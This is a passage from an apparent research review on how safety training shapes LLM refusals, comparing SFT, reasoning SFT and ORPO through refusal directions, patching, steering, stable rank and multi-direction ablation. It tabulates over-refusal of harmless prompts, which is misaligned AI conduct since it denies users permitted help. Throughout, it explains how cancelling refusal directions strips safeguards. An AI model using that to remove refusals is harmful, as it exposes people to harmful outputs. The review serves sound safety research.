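The first method is plain SFT. The second is reasoning SFT, in which the example answers begin by explaining why the request is safe or harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these explanations. When a user asks how to deceive a doctor into prescribing drugs, for example, the trained model first writes that the request involves deception and health risks, then declines.

The third method is ORPO. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes it as supervised learning combined with a preference term. The quantity that training reduces is

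$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \ln \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_b}{1-p_b} - \ln\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}\right)$$

where *L*<sub>SFT</sub> is the ordinary SFT loss on the better answer, and *p<sub>b</sub>* and *p<sub>w</sub>* are the model's average per-token probabilities for the better and worse answers. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. If both probabilities are 0.5, that term is 0.69 before weighting. If the worse answer's probability falls to 0.2, the term drops to 0.22. An ORPO model therefore learns from examples of what not to write, which the SFT models never see. DPO also uses pairs, but it measures preferences relative to a fixed reference copy of the model, and ORPO needs no such copy.

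The two SFT methods used the same 20,000 prompts: 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 about safety. ORPO needs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it from a public safety dataset. That set seems to leave out the ordinary instructions, so any difference between ORPO and the other methods could come from the prompts as well as the training objective.

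### How well the models refused

The table gives two error rates. Attack success is the share of 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, that the model answered harmfully. Some of these prompts are plain requests, and others hide the request in a role-play or a simple code. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of Coke, that the model refused.

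| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: over-refusal | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning SFT | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

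Plain SFT had the highest attack success of the three methods in every model, and also the highest over-refusal. ORPO did best against attacks in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it led reasoning SFT by only two prompts, 16 against 18. Reasoning SFT had less of an advantage over plain SFT on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. It reduced attack success by only a few points in Llama and Gemma, and not at all in Qwen. ORPO was still clearly ahead on these prompts, with attack success rates of 21.8% in Llama, 3.4% in Gemma and 18.8% in Qwen.

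Other studies find that preference training can make refusals more selective. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gave several models SFT on multilingual safety data and then DPO. In Olmo-3-7B Instruct, SFT cut attack success on one of their tests from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised refusals of matched harmless prompts from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then lowered both, to 2.9% and 19.8%, although over-refusal rose on a different benchmark. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that adding DPO reduced false refusals in Hausa to 11% while the model still refused every harmful prompt. But the refusals became less fluent, and about 95% of them scored as low quality.

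All these tests change only the prompt, so they don't measure what happens when somebody alters the model. A model can do well on them and still stop refusing once it is altered. Google's own instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B refused nearly every harmful prompt until Du and colleagues cancelled its refusal direction.

### Comparing refusal directions

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at each layer of every model, using the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They compared the directions by cosine similarity,

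$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

In all three model families, training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma, the similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 in the late layers. The written reasoning is a more plausible cause of this pattern than the training prompts, which can't explain it because SFT and reasoning SFT shared prompts and ORPO had its own.

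The strength of the refusal direction also varied with the training method. Because activations grow from layer to layer, Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of each refusal direction by the average length of the activations at the same layer. In the Llama and Qwen models trained with SFT or ORPO, this relative strength peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then declined. In those trained with reasoning SFT, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Gemma followed this pattern less closely. Its reasoning model had two separate groups of layers where the direction was strong, and in its ORPO model the direction became unusually strong in the late layers.

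The gradual rise might partly reflect timing. An SFT model starts its refusal as soon as the prompt ends, while a reasoning model may still have to write its explanation before settling on whether to refuse. Timing can't fully explain the rise, because the Llama reasoning model sometimes refused plain harmful requests without writing any reasoning first, and its direction still strengthened gradually.

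A larger uncertainty is chance variation between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the refusal directions from resampled prompts and mostly got similarities above 0.9, so the choice of prompts mattered little. But they trained only one model for each combination of method and base model. Two SFT runs with different random seeds might also have different refusal directions, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the difference between methods is due to chance.

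### How activation patching works

A refusal direction shows how activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but not which parts of the model turn that difference into a refusal. To find those parts, researchers use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The model continues with "Paris".
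2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The model continues with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and word position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Otherwise, that information was somewhere else. Researchers repeat the third step at many layers and positions.

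To study refusal, Nguyen and colleagues ran a harmful prompt and replaced the activation at one layer with the activation from a harmless prompt. They then compared the scores that the model gave to its likeliest refusal token and its likeliest compliance token. With *D* as the refusal score minus the compliance score, the effect of the replacement is

$$\Delta = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}{D_{\text{harmless}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}$$

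Suppose *D* is 6 for the harmful prompt and −4 for the harmless one. If the replacement lowers *D* from 6 to 1, then Δ = (1 − 6)/(−4 − 6) = 0.5, so the model has moved halfway from refusing to complying. A Δ of 1 means it has moved all the way, and 0 means the replacement had no effect. If *D* instead rises to 8, then Δ = −0.2, which indicates that the original activation was suppressing refusal.

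Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) emphasise in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching results need careful interpretation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using a different metric or way of altering the activations could lead to different conclusions about the same model. The formula above, for example, compares only two tokens, so it gives little information about what the model would write after them.

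### Which components carry refusal

The effect peaked in the late layers of all nine models. This is partly a result of the method, because the last layer's activation determines the next token, so replacing it largely replaces the answer. Differences between the models' components are more informative.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between word positions, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Nguyen and colleagues patched the MLPs in the five layers with the largest effects. They first used a faster approximation to choose candidate attention heads. This approximation can get even the sign of an effect wrong, so it may have missed some heads that matter.

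| Base model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head has the largest effect and holds refusal back | One MLP has by far the largest effect and promotes refusal | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Similar effects from all tested components | Uneven effects, mainly from MLPs | Similar effects from all tested components |
| Qwen | Mainly MLPs that promote refusal | Mainly MLPs, one of which holds refusal back | Mainly MLPs that promote refusal |

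These results depended heavily on the base model. MLPs mattered most in Qwen after every kind of training, while attention heads were prominent in Llama after plain SFT. Training also made a difference within each family. In Llama, the same attention head suppressed refusal under all three methods, but its effect weakened from −0.33 after SFT to −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. The main MLP in the reasoning version had an effect of +0.90.

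Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between families to architecture, but that is only one possible explanation, because the three base models come from three companies and also differ in their pretraining data and much else. They also suggest that Gemma may differ because of distillation, which means it learned partly from the outputs of a larger model, but they did not test this.

Some of the details are also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of components changed considerably in Gemma's SFT and ORPO models, with average rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 (1 would mean an identical order), but hardly changed in its reasoning model, at 0.93. The larger changes are unsurprising if many components have nearly equal effects. The labels also varied between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model with matched settings, with 18 of 256 harmless prompts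 changing from refusal to compliance.

### Can one method provide everything?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe training should have three properties. Refusal should not depend on a few components, making a model safer should not damage its other abilities, and developers should be able to correct its safety behaviour with small, local changes. They conclude that none of their methods has all three and call this an "alignment trilemma".

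Their evidence comes largely from steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to a model's activations while it runs. In Gemma's reasoning model, steering towards refusal cut attack success on 250 prompts from 36.0% to 17.2% and left accuracy on general-knowledge questions almost unchanged. In Qwen's SFT model, it cut attack success from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy fell from 59% to 30%. Fairly weak steering dropped the Llama models' accuracy to between 0% and 4%. Random guessing among the four answer options would score about 25%, so these models had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

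More local changes worked poorly. Steering a single attention head had little benefit in Gemma and made Llama repeat one word or the question. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma's reasoning model in the layers identified by patching, attack success fell by only about 5 points, compared with nearly 19 in the layers where the refusal direction was strongest.

These results support the observation that no method did well on everything. They are weaker evidence for a trilemma, in which gaining one property means losing another, because three methods on three base models are too few to establish one. The drawbacks that Nguyen and colleagues cite also match their criteria only loosely. They fault reasoning SFT for the extra time it spends on written reasoning, although speed is not one of the three properties. They say that ORPO fails to keep safety separate from ability because it refuses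 too many harmless prompts, yet the Gemma ORPO model kept its accuracy under steering.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how hard the refusals are to remove. Nguyen and colleagues mostly strengthened refusal and never ran direction ablation. They steered away from refusal in only two of the nine models, to reduce over-refusal. In Gemma's ORPO model, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen's SFT model, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, and attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. These results can't establish that ORPO makes refusals harder to remove, because the two models also differ in their base model and starting rates, and the steering was mild enough to leave most refusals in place.

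### Changes from one training stage to the next

Du and colleagues compared refusal directions in Llama models before and after post-training, and found that the base model's direction had very low similarity to those of the SFT and Instruct models. Adding the base model's direction on harmless prompts raised the base model's refusals from 1% to 59%, but made the Instruct model refuse only 8% of them. The Instruct model's own direction made it refuse all of them.

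Post-training does not change every direction in this way. Du and colleagues also computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and the one from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained models as the ones computed from those models.

The refusal directions in the Llama comparison came from different word positions in the prompt, which could account for some of the difference between them. The Gemma comparison is cleaner because both directions came from the same layer and position. Cancelling the base model's direction left Gemma's instruction-tuned version refusing 87% of harmful prompts, while cancelling its own direction left it refusing none. The small Qwen-1.5 model was an exception, with only 13% refused after cancelling the base model's direction, close to the 4% refused after cancelling the chat model's own. Post-training seems to replace the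 inherited direction in some models and to keep much of it in others.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* follows the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and ablation barely changed that. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal direction, but ablating that direction reduced refusals much less than it did in the DPO and later checkpoints. These drops are directly comparable because all the post-trained checkpoints refused nearly every prompt before ablation.

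This resembles the Llama results, where the Tulu SFT model kept most of its refusals and Meta's Instruct model lost nearly all of them. The OLMo checkpoints at least come from one developer and one training sequence, but the author says the comparison still does not isolate the effect of any stage, because the checkpoints differ in data and training history as well as objectives.

Du and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a strong tendency to refuse, which preference training then weakens. The Llama and OLMo results fit this suggestion, as do the over-refusal results from Neuwinger and colleagues. In another experiment by Du and colleagues, adding the base model's direction made the Tulu SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the Instruct model. None of these studies tested the suggestion directly.

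In OLMo, the refusal direction after SFT was already closely aligned with the final model's and had similar strength across layers, so the change did not come with a new direction. The activations after SFT were also spread over about as many directions as in the later checkpoints. A more direct test would take copies of one SFT checkpoint, train some with DPO and the others with an equal amount of further SFT on the same prompts, and compare how many refusals each loses.

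## Why does some refusal training leave refusals easy to remove?

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (August 2026), Andrey Labunets argues that the first word of the example refusals developers use in training affects how easily someone can remove refusals later. If most of the examples begin with the same word, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry", training pushes the model's activations in the same direction for every harmful prompt. Refusal then depends on only a few directions, so cancelling one of them removes much of the model's tendency to refuse.

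### Safety training acts mostly on the first few words

Researchers had already noticed that chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to two models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Arditi and colleagues saw the same tendency in each model they studied.

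A refusal phrase at the start of an answer largely determines what follows. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama-2 base model begin its answers with such a phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had no safety training, but it had learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the start of its answers.

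To see whether this happens, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared each chat model with its base model at every position in them. They used the KL divergence,

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token *k*. It is 0 when the models agree. Suppose that only "I" and "Sure" are possible, and that the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then 1.54. If the probabilities further into the answer are 0.5 and 0.5 for the chat model and 0.45 and 0.55 for the base model, it is only 0.005. In the real models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

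Refusals can be easy to remove when training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" suggests that this happens because training examples don't begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal phrase rarely produces a harmful continuation, so it is rarely penalised for one.

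*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mathematical explanation. SFT pushes up the score of each token in an example refusal in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. If the base model gives the opening word a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.95, because the sentence has become predictable, the opening word is pushed 19 times as hard. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next word of a refusal did rise sharply after the first few positions. But it levelled off at roughly 0.5, whereas the theorem assumes values close to 1, so the later words still have some influence on training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens are part of the context for all later ones, so the parameters that shape them also receive a training signal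 from the rest of the answer.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, but some newer training methods affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples and reports about three times as much total suppression of unsafe answers as standard DPO in three models. The average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and also finds a change that lasts through the whole answer.

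Even when refusal training mainly changes the first few words of a response, the model's activations can still differ between harmful and harmless answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into unfinished answers. The longer the answer was, the more clearly the activations at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

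### From repeated openings to a shared direction

Qi and colleagues studied which words safety training changes, and Labunets connects those words to directions in the activations. Just before a model writes the first word of its answer, it has a final-layer activation, *h*. It scores each possible token by multiplying *h* by that token's output vector, *w*. Training the model to begin with token *r* pushes *h* in the direction

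$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the model currently gives to token *k*. The push is towards the output vector of the desired word and away from the average output vector of the words the model would otherwise write.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Harmful prompts cover unrelated subjects, such as explosives and fraud. But if all the example refusals begin with "I", the output vector of "I" is part of every push.
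2. The pushes are therefore nearly parallel, unless the second term differs a lot from prompt to prompt or cancels the first.
3. Training produces these pushes by changing weights throughout the model, so activations in earlier layers also move in only a few directions.
4. Over many training steps, the activations for harmful prompts move away from those for harmless prompts along these few directions. The average difference is the refusal direction, so ablating it removes much of what training added.

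A small example shows why variety could help. Suppose a model begins every answer with "Sure", whose output vector is (1, 1), and the output vectors of "I" and "This" are (4, 1) and (1, 4). Training it to begin with "I" instead gives a push of (3, 0), and training it to begin with "This" gives one of (0, 3).

If the refusals to two harmful prompts both begin with "I", both pushes are (3, 0), and so is their average. Cancelling that direction removes both pushes completely. If one refusal begins with "I" and the other with "This", the pushes are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and their average is (1.5, 1.5). Cancelling this direction turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5), so some of the refusal training survives, because the push still raises "I" relative to "Sure", but half as strongly as before.

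### Stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets uses the stable rank. It is the total squared length of the vectors divided by the largest amount of squared length that lies along any single direction. For a matrix *M* whose rows are the vectors, this is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

In the small example, the two identical pushes have a total squared length of 18, all along one direction, so their stable rank is 1. The two pushes at right angles also total 18, but no single direction contains more than 9, so their stable rank is 2.

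*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) describes the stable rank as a measure of how nearly the rows and columns of a matrix line up. The ordinary rank counts every independent direction, however weak. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny change to a matrix can alter its ordinary rank but hardly changes its stable rank. In their example, each direction of a matrix is half as strong as the one before it. With 100 directions, the ordinary rank is 100, but the stable rank is only about 4/3.

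Labunets proves a lemma that connects the stable rank to the training data. Give each example refusal a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. Each row has length 1, so *N* refusals have a total squared length of *N*. The columns are at right angles to each other, so the most that any direction can contain is the number of refusals with the commonest opening, *c*<sub>max</sub>. Therefore

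$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the commonest opening}}$$

The table applies the lemma to 80 refusals.

| First words of the 80 refusals | Uses of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 80 | 1 |
| Eight different words, ten uses each | 10 | 8 |
| Eight different words, one of them used 56 times | 56 | 1.43 |

A developer who writes eight openings but uses one of them 70% of the time is therefore much closer to having one opening than eight. Varying the wording after the first word doesn't change this number. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes safety training with 20 refusal templates, meant to keep the model from overfitting to one pattern, but at least three of them begin "I'm sorry, but". Most refusal datasets are private, as *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) notes, so outsiders can rarely check for such repetition.

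The lemma applies to the words in the training data, but their variety can affect ablation only if it also reaches the activations in the middle of the model. Labunets proves that it can in an idealised case, where each layer multiplies the pushes for all prompts by the same invertible matrix. If each matrix stretches some vectors up to κ times as much as others, the stable rank can change by a factor of at most κ² per layer. This guarantee is weak. With κ = 2 and eight layers, the factor could be as large as 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum. Real layers also act differently on different prompts, so whether the variety survives has to be measured.

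### Do training pushes match refusal activations?

All of the measurements come from one single-author preprint and one small model, OLMo 2 1B Instruct. Labunets first tested whether the activation changes caused by training resemble the model's refusal activations, meaning its activations for harmful prompts minus its average activation for harmless ones. The test used 60 prompts from each of seven collections. For each prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step toward the first word of a refusal, recorded how the activations changed, and then restored the original weights.

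At a middle layer, these steps moved the activations along the refusal direction. Steps towards the first word of a non-refusal, or towards a random English word, moved them the opposite way. The changes and the refusal activations also had similar stable ranks, between about 1 and 3, where the maximum for sixty vectors is 60. At least about a third of each set's squared length therefore lay along a single direction.

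The match was only partial in other respects. The main direction of the training changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 56 degrees. Labunets also compared how individual prompts differed from the average. In the last layer, training steps towards refusals matched the refusal activations better than other steps. In the middle layer, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the training step was towards a refusal.

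The steps also started from a finished model, so they show how one more refusal example would change it, which may differ from how its original training produced the refusal direction. Labunets considered only the first word of each answer and took each step separately, whereas real training uses whole answers and combines many examples in each step.

### Two tests without retraining

Labunets then varied the openings without changing the model's weights. One test paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals whose opening words came from pools of 1 to 16. The stable rank of the resulting training pushes rose with the size of the pool. Because the prompts stayed the same, their subject matter can't explain the increase. The stable rank soon levelled off in the last layer, but in a middle layer it was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as in the last, so the layers amplified the variety.

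In the other test, which included ablation, Labunets chose nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused. The sets differed in how many different opening words appeared in the example refusals that came with the prompts, again from 1 to 16. In the sets with more openings, the model's refusal activations had a higher stable rank. In the sets with a higher stable rank, ablation increased harmful answers less and reduced refusals slightly less.

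This is weak evidence about training, because the model had the same weights throughout. Prompts whose example refusals begin differently may also differ more in subject or style, which alone could spread out the activations. The model's own refusals began with far fewer different words than the example refusals did, so the variety in the examples may partly reflect variety in the prompts.

### Fine-tuning with varied openings

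The most direct test involved training the model. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry prompts that OLMo 2 1B Instruct would normally answer and paired them with refusals. Five copies of the model learned from refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 opening words, each used about equally often. By the lemma, the stable ranks of these training targets were 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. (Sharing 40 refusals among 12 openings means using at least one of them four times, which limits the stable rank to 10.)

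Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least about 60% of the prompts, which largely avoids unequal starting levels. Copies trained on more openings had refusal activations with a higher stable rank, and they lost fewer refusals when Labunets ablated one direction. The largest refusal drop during training was 55 points with eight openings and 37.5 points with sixteen.

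On 40 prompts, those drops are 22 and 15 lost refusals. If they came from independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them would be about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. The difference between eight and sixteen openings could therefore be due to chance. The pattern across all five copies is better evidence, but only one copy was trained with each number of openings, and another training run might give a different order.

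Training length could also have contributed. The copies needed different numbers of training steps to reach the 60% level, and in the two that Labunets followed over time, the refusal drop peaked early and then shrank as training continued. A copy trained for longer might have lost fewer refusals for that reason alone. Labunets argues that comparing the copies when they first reach 60% measures ablation when it is most effective.

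The result may also not apply to ordinary safety training. The fine-tuning used a few harmless prompts on one subject and started from a model that could already refuse. Labunets calculated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test the ablation, so the results don't show what would happen on new prompts.

### What other studies add

Evidence from another model suggests that varying how refusals open need not make a model less safe. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They trained one version on refusals that opened with standard phrases, and another on refusals that opened with 15 handwritten alternatives. Both versions complied with 2% of harmful requests on each of two tests. The table shows how often the models answered harmless questions that sound harmful, such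 as how to blow up a balloon.

| Opening of the safety examples | Harmless questions answered, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal phrases | 39% | 41% |
| 15 varied refusal phrases | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% | 46% |
| No set opening, explanation only | 71% | 60% |

Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the explanations made the model refuse harmless questions more often, though the phrase is unrelated to refusing. This suggests that repetition itself affects what a model learns. Kim and Kim think that fixed openings encourage a model to react to individual words, such as "blow up", instead of the meaning of the request. Their results show that varied openings can reduce unnecessary refusals, but they did not test whether varied openings also make refusals harder to remove by ablation.

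The training method can also affect how concentrated refusal is. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies a method that adds disturbances to a model's activations during training. The strongest direction accounted for more than 54% of the variance in the trained model's refusal activations, versus about 49% and 44% in two comparison models. If these are shares of total squared length, the stable ranks are about 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3.

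Stable rank does not explain every difference in resistance, since it was about the same in OLMo's SFT checkpoint as in the less resistant DPO checkpoint. Labunets cautions that stable rank measures how spread out the activations are, not how strong the refusal signal is or how much the model's behaviour depends on that signal. The mathematical argument covers only SFT, so it does not explain what DPO changed.

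Labunets concludes that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence. The experiments cancelled only one direction at a time, and cancelling several might remove the refusals that remained. Labunets leaves that test to later work and notes that cancelling more directions would succeed only if the same directions worked on new prompts and cancelling them did not damage the model's other abilities.

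## Can a refusal look resistant only because of the method used to test it?

Labunets cancelled only one direction at a time, as most studies of refusal directions do. If a model keeps refusing after such a test, its refusals may be hard to remove, or the test may have been inadequate. Refusal may depend on several directions when the test cancels only one, or the researchers may have estimated the direction badly. Later layers may make up for what the intervention removed, and some architectures weaken the intervention. In each case the model looks resistant, though its refusal training may not have made refusals any harder to remove.

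### One direction or several?

If refusal involves several directions, a test that cancels only one may or may not work, depending on how the model combines them. Suppose two signals in the activations affect refusal. If the model refuses only when both are present, cancelling either one stops the refusal, so the test works. If either signal is enough, the model still refuses after one is cancelled because the other remains.

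Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting average activations. They wanted directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal more likely, and cancelling it should stop refusals of harmful prompts without changing how the model treats harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with *N* dimensions contains every direction of the form

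$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the *b*s are at right angles to each other and at least one λ is above zero. If *b*<sub>1</sub> is (1, 0) and *b*<sub>2</sub> is (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it includes (3, 4) but not (3, −4). Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger cones worked less well in the smaller models, perhaps because those models have less room for separate directions. An activation has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

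Cancelling a single direction from inside a cone generally reduces refusals, so a wide cone gives a tester more ways to succeed. A cone therefore does not by itself explain why a test with one direction would fail.

Separate mechanisms would be a bigger problem for the test. Directions at right angles may not be separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues cancelled one of two such directions, the activations in later layers also contained less of the other. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if cancelling either one left the other equally present at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this stricter standard and still affected refusal more than random directions did. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, cancelling more of them together removed more refusals, which suggests that each had its own effect on refusal.

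Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation can also find a direction that controls refusals when manipulated, even if the model normally makes little use of it. The team did find altered prompts that weakened one of the independent directions, so prompts can affect at least that one.

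A tester may not need to cancel every direction that can control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that control it reliably, beyond which extra directions add little. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, that number was one, even though several distinct directions worked about equally well. This fits both the original single-direction result and the cones.

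Five directions did not, however, reliably control refusals that came from an instruction to refuse every request. The evidence is limited to two models and 50 prompts per condition. In Qwen, cancelling three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues counted only coherent answers as successes, so some of Qwen's apparent resistance came from damage to the model.

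### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared eleven sets of prompts, seven of which concern safety or content policy. The other four contain requests that treat the model as a person, requests with missing information, questions with no determinate answer, and requests for something the model cannot do, such as transcribing a recording.

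In Gemma-2-9B, each set of requests had its own refusal direction, and any two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were closer, at 0.92. The direction for requests with missing information was nearly at right angles to the one from a test of excessive refusal.

Yet adding any of these directions to the activations had much the same effect. In the main results, each of the eleven made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of the harmless ones. Percentages this high leave little room to see differences between the directions. With weaker steering, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction.

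The choice of direction also changed how the model worded its refusals. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady and added the direction for incomplete requests, the model answered that it did not understand the question. Joad and colleagues attribute the directions' similar effects to a core of internal features that all eleven kinds of refusal share, and the differences in style to other features.

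They then cancelled a single safety direction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, and measured remaining refusal on 47 prompts from each set.

| Prompts | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safety and content-policy sets (range) | 0–15% | 2–43% | 0–17% |
| Treating the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Missing information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
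| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Refusals fell close to zero on most of the safety sets. On the other four, Joad and colleagues reported remaining refusal of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, though Llama and Qwen were well below that on requests with missing information. A tester who used only those four sets might have concluded that all three models were moderately resistant, while one who used only hate speech would have concluded that none were.

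The columns are not directly comparable because Joad and colleagues tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen only on prompts that Gemma had refused before the intervention. Gemma's figures are therefore the share of its original refusals that remained, while those for Llama and Qwen also depend on how often each model refused at the start.

Some of the remaining refusals may also not come from a second refusal mechanism. A text model cannot transcribe a recording, with or without the cancellation. The judge also tended to count requests for clarification as refusals. In one example, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked about the friend's tastes, and the judge labelled that question a refusal. These explanations are less convincing for the safety set on which Llama still refused 43% of the prompts.

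### Training two kinds of refusal under one protocol

Released models learn different kinds of refusal at different stages of training and from different data, so a difference between two kinds might reflect a model's training history. To reduce this problem, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families the same additional training. The models learned to decline first questions beyond their knowledge and then harmful requests. The opposite order made the models noticeably less capable.

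The researchers also matched the prompts, in 213 groups of four. A group might contain a request for the phone number of someone who does not exist, the same request about a real person whose number is private, and a harmless, answerable version of each. They calculated each of the two refusal directions as the average difference between one kind of refused prompt and its answerable version.

At the layer where they agreed most, these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.75 in the newly trained models. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length, before and after the new training, lay along a common direction halfway between the two. That figure adds no new information, because it follows from the similarity *c*:

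$$\text{shared length} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

A similarity of 0.75 gives 0.94. Two directions at right angles, with a similarity of 0, would still give 0.71.

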